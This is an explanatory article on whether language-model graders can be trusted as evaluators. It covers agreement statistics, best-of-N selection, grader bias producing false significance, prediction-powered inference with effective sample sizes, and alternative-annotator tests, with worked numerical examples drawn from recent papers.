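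When people disagree, the agreement rate between them falls much more than a grader's agreement rate with the majority. Suppose five people answer a yes/no question and split three to two. Only four of the ten pairs agree, while a coin flip matches the majority half the time, so the coin flip seems to do better than people on such questions. When all five agree, every pair agrees and the coin flip still matches only half the time. A data set with enough contested items can therefore make even a random grader look as good as a person, as Elangovan and colleagues confirmed with simulated labels.

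The first remedy Elangovan and colleagues propose is to report results separately for items with high and low human agreement. This shows how the grader does where the right answer is clear, which matters most for uses such as medicine. But the second row of the table overstates the gap between the grader and people. People score 1.00 there because the researchers selected items on which all five raters agreed, and a sixth person would not match those five every time.

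By a rough calculation, a sixth person would agree with a unanimous five about 93% of the time. This assumes that the chance of a person choosing an item's main answer varies between items according to a beta distribution, fitted to the observed shares of unanimous and four-to-one items. The grader agreed with the five on 89% of the unanimous items, so it trails a person by about 4 percentage points, not 11. The fairest benchmark is a person whose ratings did not help decide which group an item belongs to.

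Their second remedy is for ratings that depend on taste, where no single answer is right. They group items by median human rating and compare the distribution of human ratings in each group with the grader's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If people give a group of items 20% threes, 60% fours and 20% fives, a grader that gives only fours has a divergence of 0.24, and one that gives only threes has 0.61. They then average the results across groups, weighted by group size. Elangovan and colleagues recommend this as a supplement to correlation, since a grader can have the right mix of ratings in a group but assign them to the wrong items.

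The way researchers combine repeated scores can affect the correlation. Elangovan and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet's scores with human ratings on about 224 news summaries where all three experts gave the same relevance rating. Rho was 0.49 when they used the median of the model's scores and 0.60 when they used the mean. Means of many scores take more distinct values than medians, which leaves fewer ties.

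These remedies need more data than most small sets have. Splitting by agreement requires several ratings per item, and it leaves few items in each group. If 40 items had the same pattern of agreement as MNLI, about 23 would be unanimous and only six or seven would have three or fewer matching labels. The same paper includes an example of the problem with small groups. On 26 unanimous comparisons of two chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, but alpha was −0.05 because people had preferred the same chatbot in 24 of the 26.

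Their third remedy, a chart of human and machine ratings side by side, works with less data. For the coherence of news summaries, the Mistral model they tested had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 with the human median. The chart showed that the model never gave a 1 and hardly ever a 5, although the human median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

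## Whether a grader that correlates with people leads to the right decisions

Developers check a grader because they may want to use its scores to pick the best of several answers, decide whether a new prompt beats the old one, or stop paying human raters. Several recent papers tested these uses and found that graders with fairly high correlations can still lead to wrong decisions.

### Choosing the best of four answers

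A developer can improve a chatbot without retraining it by generating several answers to each prompt and showing the user the one that a grader scores highest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a 405-billion-parameter version. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and its scores had an overall Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores.

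GPT-5 chose the answer with the best reference score for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice. On average, its choices improved on random ones by only 21% as much as always choosing the best answer would have.

The overall correlation looks better than this because, like the pooled correlations discussed earlier, it mostly reflects differences between prompts. Each score is the average for its prompt plus a deviation from that average, and only the deviations matter for choosing between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so

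overall r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × (r between prompt averages) + √(0.26 × 0.19) × (r within prompts)

Landesberg measured a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. The second term is therefore 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06, and the other 0.41 comes from the prompt averages. With the same variances, a grader that could not tell two answers to the same prompt apart would still have an overall r of 0.41, and one that told them apart perfectly would have 0.63.

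If scores within a prompt are normally distributed, the share of the possible gain equals the within-prompt correlation. An answer that the grader scores one standard deviation above the prompt's average is, on average, r standard deviations better than its rivals' average. Choosing the top-scored answer therefore yields r times the gain from choosing the best one, however many answers there are. Landesberg's results for five graders on 500 of the prompts are close to this rule:

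| Grader | Overall r | Within-prompt r | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

According to Landesberg, a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% of the gain, 0.42 for 50% and 0.76 for 75%. The 0.17 threshold is too optimistic, because GPT-5 got only 21% of the gain with a correlation of 0.27. Landesberg took the reference scores as given and calls them a proxy for true quality, so these figures measure agreement with those scores and not necessarily with people. The arithmetic of mixing prompts is the same for any reference scores.

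The overall correlation can rise without the choices improving. When Landesberg rescaled the graders' scores with a curve that preserved their order, overall r rose by about 23% on average, while the share of the gain fell by 0.3 percentage points. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall r from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart.

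Ties are part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg showed GPT-5 two answers and asked which was better, only 4% of the pairs were ties. On 7,000 pairs, comparing answers directly raised the share of the gain from 21% to 61%, though 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the figures. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, so a developer has to test both methods.

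Developers usually draw all the answers from one model. Landesberg tried this on 24 prompts and found an overall correlation of 0.70, but the share of the gain was 2%. The pilot is too small to give a precise figure, but it suggests that the problem may be worse when the answers are similar.

A small annotated set gives little information about the within-prompt correlation. The 40 answers to eight prompts discussed earlier give only 32 independent deviations from the prompt averages, because estimating each average uses up one. An observed within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would have a 95% interval of about −0.08 to 0.56. By the rule above, the outcome could be anything from a slight loss to more than half of the possible gain.

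### When the grader favours one system

A grader that is too noisy to choose between single answers can still be useful for comparing two systems, because random errors mostly cancel when scores are averaged. A bias towards one system remains in the average but hardly affects the correlation.

Suppose two systems are equally good, and the average ratings from a large panel of people have a standard deviation of 1 for each system. A grader's scores equal the panel's plus a random error, and answers from the second system also get 0.3 points too much, perhaps because they are longer. With 200 answers from each system, an ordinary significance test on the grader's scores finds a difference this often:

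| Standard deviation of the random error | Correlation with people | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.99 | 85% |

An unbiased grader would produce a false finding 5% of the time. The graders in the table all have the same bias, but it is easier to detect when the scores are less noisy, so the grader with the highest correlation produces false findings most often. The bias barely lowers the correlation, because a shift of 0.3 in half the answers adds only 0.0225 to a variance of at least 1. Spearman's rho would be about as high, since the shift changes the order of few answers.

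*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, by Ian Arawjo, reports a similar pattern from much larger simulations, which varied the grader's bias and noise and the type of score. For scores from 1 to 5, false findings were most common when the quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement. The false-finding rate fell to the intended 5% only above 0.99. For continuous scores, false findings became steadily more common as Pearson's r rose. For yes/no labels, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 about 37% of tests still gave a false finding. These rates depend on the biases that Arawjo built into the simulations, so they do not show how often real graders produce false findings.

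Arawjo also gives an example with real scores. Trained raters had scored 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Their average scores for the topics were between 3.06 and 3.15, with no significant difference (p = 0.47). Six language models scored the same essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, these averages had a weighted kappa of 0.66 and a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings.

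Many papers would treat this as good enough to use the machine scores alone. Arawjo chose the four topics because their human averages were nearly equal, but the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of several groups, gave p = 0.00019 on the machine scores, and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. The models had scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. Because Arawjo selected the topics this way, the example shows that such errors happen, but not how common they are.

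Bias can also hide a real difference. In an example Arawjo constructed, new instructions improved an AI system's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened it, and the grader was biased towards long answers. On 60 items, the grader scored the new version 0.08 points lower, with an interval of −1.15 to 0.98. On 15 items per version that a person had also scored, the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between the grader and the person was 0.83, so even a measure that penalises bias did not reveal the problem.

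High agreement on yes/no scores doesn't guarantee correct decisions either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a grader can agree with the true scores 90% of the time and still put a system's average 10 percentage points too high or too low. If it errs in opposite directions for two systems, it can rank them wrongly even when their true scores differ by almost 20 points.

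They also prove that a grader can completely reverse the ranking of systems that are more accurate than it is. Suppose a grader marks answers to 100 yes/no questions by comparing them with its own answers, 80 of which are right. System A answers those 80 questions and five others correctly, so its true score is 85. System B answers the 80 and 15 others correctly, so its true score is 95. The grader gives A 95, because A shares its wrong answer on 15 questions, and gives B 85, because B shares its wrong answer on five. For each system, the grader's marks agree with the true marks on 80 of the 100 questions, but the correlation between the two sets of marks is −0.10.

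### Correcting the grader with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses a few human labels to estimate the grader's bias and remove it. Suppose a developer wants the average quality of 1,000 answers on a scale of 1 to 10. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. The grader scores all 1,000 answers.
2. People score 50 of them, drawn at random.
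3. The developer subtracts the grader's average on those 50 from the human average.
4. The developer adds this difference to the grader's average on the other 950.

If people average 6.9 on the 50 answers and the grader averages 7.5, the difference is −0.6. If the grader averages 7.4 on the other 950, the corrected estimate is 7.4 − 0.6 = 6.8. This is the same as subtracting 0.1 from the human average of 6.9 because the grader's scores suggest that the 50 answers are slightly better than the rest. The estimate is correct on average however biased the grader is, because the bias affects both of the grader's averages and cancels.

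The simple version can be less precise than using the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for yes/no labels. In the earlier table of 100 answers, people said yes to 30% and the grader to 50%. If the grader also labels 900 more answers, the estimated share of yeses has a standard error of 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 from the 100 human labels alone. The error is larger because the grader's many mistakes add noise to the estimate of its bias.

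The usual remedy is to put a weight between 0 and 1 on the grader's part of the estimate. In the 1,000-answer example, the estimate becomes 6.9 − 0.1 × weight, so a weight of 0 gives the human average and a weight of 1 gives the simple version. Dorner and colleagues derive the weight that minimizes the variance, which equals the slope of a regression of human scores on grader scores, reduced by the share of answers that people scored. If the two sets of scores have the same spread, a correlation of 0.63 gives a weight of 0.60 and an estimate of 6.84, and a correlation of 0.33 gives a weight of 0.31 and an estimate of 6.87. With the best weight, the standard error in the yes/no example falls to 4.2 points, below the error from the human labels alone.

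With the best weight, the variance is the variance of the human-only average multiplied by 1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N), where ρ is the correlation between grader and people, N_lab is the number of answers that people scored, and N is the total. Dividing N_lab by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a grader:

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

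For a correlation of 0.33, ρ² is 0.109 and N_eff = 50 / (1 − 0.109 × 0.95) = 56. Other correlations give these figures for 50 human labels:

| Correlation | Squared | Effective labels, 1,000 answers | Effective labels, unlimited answers | Narrowing of the interval, 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.11 | 56 | 56 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 66 | 67 | 13% |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 81 | 83 | 21% |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 128 | 139 | 37% |
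| 0.90 | 0.81 | 217 | 263 | 52% |

A grader with a correlation of 0.33 saves about six human labels out of 56, and scoring more answers with it does not help. The correlation affects how much the grader improves the estimate's precision, but not whether the estimate is biased. With only 50 labels, the interval for the correlation runs from 0.06 to 0.56, which corresponds to between 50 and 71 effective labels.

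Pearson's r and Spearman's rho can differ widely on the same scores, so the correlation in the formula must match the planned analysis. Pearson's r applies to averages and to tests on averages, such as the t-test. Arawjo predicted that Spearman's rho applies to rank tests such as Mann–Whitney and Wilcoxon, and simulations confirmed this for small and moderate differences between groups. For large differences, the formula overstates the gain on rank tests. In a comparison of two systems, N_lab is the number of human labels for each system.

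### How good the grader has to be

Arawjo advises aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a correlation of 0.63), with the 0.2 mentioned earlier (a correlation of 0.45) as the minimum. In simulations with 1,000 answers, a grader with a squared correlation of 0.4 multiplied the effective number of human labels by 1.57 on average and by 1.36 in the worst case. A grader at 0.2 multiplied it by only 1.06 in the worst case.

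The thresholds are judgments about when the gain is large enough to justify using a grader, and the formula has no such cut-off. With 50 labels for 1,000 answers, a squared correlation of 0.2 should still give a gain of 1.23. With 30 labels for 300 answers, even a squared correlation of 0.4 adds only about 17 effective labels, and it may be easier to label 17 more answers. A smaller gain could be worthwhile for a large collection that experts have to grade.

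Small gains are also unreliable, because the weight is estimated from the human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested the weighted method on 5,360 real comparisons in which a language model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's. It drew 100 to 500 comparisons with human labels and 1,000 or 2,000 without, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination. The weighted method had only a slightly smaller error than the human labels alone. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and the accompanying package, evalstats, reports no results below 15.

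Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes/no scores, any unbiased method that uses only the scores and not the content of the prompts multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is Pearson's correlation between the grader's scores and the true ones. At r = 0.33, the limit is 1.12.

They also prove that r² is at most 0.5 when the grader agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated system succeeds at its task. For example, a grader that is right 85% of the time, used on a system that succeeds 90% of the time, can at most double the effective number of human labels. In their experiments on two benchmarks, the gain was rarely more than double, and only when the best models of the time graded much weaker ones. This limit does not apply when grading is much easier than the task, because the grader can then be right more often than the system it evaluates.

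The method in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* avoids the first limit because it uses the content. It fits a regression to predict on which comparisons the language model will agree with people. Its error was clearly smaller than the ordinary weighted method's on the same data.

The correction requires the labelled answers to be a random sample. If a developer labels the shortest answers because they are quicker to read, and the grader favours long ones, the estimated bias will be wrong. The correction also requires that nobody adjust the grader's prompt after looking at the labelled answers, because the grader would then make fewer errors on them than on the rest. Bloom's developers avoided this problem by labelling their 40 transcripts after the prompt was finished.

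On the 860 essays, the corrected test gave p = 0.31, while the uncorrected test gave p = 0.00019. The squared correlation for this test was 0.42, so 30 human labels per topic gave about as much precision as 47 would have without the machine scores. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of labelled essays, and the corrected test found a difference between topics in 15 of them, or 5%. The uncorrected result does not depend on which essays people label, so every researcher who ran the uncorrected test on those machine scores would have reported a false difference.

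### Replacing a human rater

How high a grader's correlation needs to be depends on how much people agree on the task. A grader with a correlation of 0.5 may be as good as a person on a task where people disagree, and much worse on one where they agree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that uses human raters as the standard. It needs at least three raters, and they recommend 50 to 100 items.

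The researcher leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether that person's rating of each item or the grader's is closer to the remaining raters' ratings. The closer one wins, and a tie counts as a win for both. Suppose three people rate an answer 5, 4 and 4, and the grader gives it a 4. If the researcher leaves out the first person, the grader wins because it matches the other two exactly. If the researcher leaves out the second, the grader and that person tie because both gave a 4.

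For each person, the researcher calculates the share of items on which the grader did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the grader. A significance test then checks whether the grader's share is above the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of machine ratings, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The grader passes if the test is significant for at least half of the people, after correcting for multiple tests.

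Some of their results show how the verdict can differ from the correlation:

| Ratings | r between people | Grader | r with people | Share of people beaten | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of prompts | 0.41 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 92% | Pass |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.67 | GPT-4o | 0.80 | 90% | Pass |
| Skin lesions | 0.77 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 100% | Pass |
| Skin lesions | 0.77 | GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0% | Fail |
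| News summaries | 0.74 | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0% | Fail |

GPT-4o-mini passes on prompt quality with a correlation of 0.46 because people agree with each other no better than that. GPT-4o fails on skin lesions, where people agree well, even though its correlation is 0.67.

Whether a grader passes depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on nearly every data set when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The figures in the table also come from full data sets. With three raters and 100 items, the average share of people that GPT-4o-mini beat on prompt quality fell from 92% to 48%. Failing the test on a small set is therefore weak evidence against a grader.

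A grader can also pass without being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. People gave news summaries the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. A Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores passed on this criterion, although its correlation with people's ratings across all four criteria was only 0.12. The stronger models gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving items with rare ratings more weight in such cases.

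The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is seldom possible with crowdworkers. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, replace one of the three with the grader's rating, and measure how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. They repeat this hundreds of times. The grader passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1 in at least 95% of the repeats. If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, the fall must be less than 0.04.

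In simulations with 100 items, this test accepted 88% of the graders that were better than the simulated people and less than 5% of the worse ones. Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 data sets, though not every model on every data set. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases, and in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. The second figure is probably too high, because choosing the best of several methods on the same items gives a poor grader several chances to pass. On one image data set with known correct labels, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

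The margin grows as people agree less, so even a grader that answers at random can pass the test when human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

Neither test would catch the biased grader from the example with two equally good systems. If that grader makes no random errors, its score is never more than 0.3 from the average of a large panel, while a single person with a reliability of 0.5 is typically off by a whole point. The grader would pass as a replacement for one person, but it would still give a false difference between the systems 85% of the time, because its bias, unlike a person's random errors, does not average out over 200 answers. A team that has replaced its raters with such a grader still needs some human ratings of each system's answers before it compares the systems.
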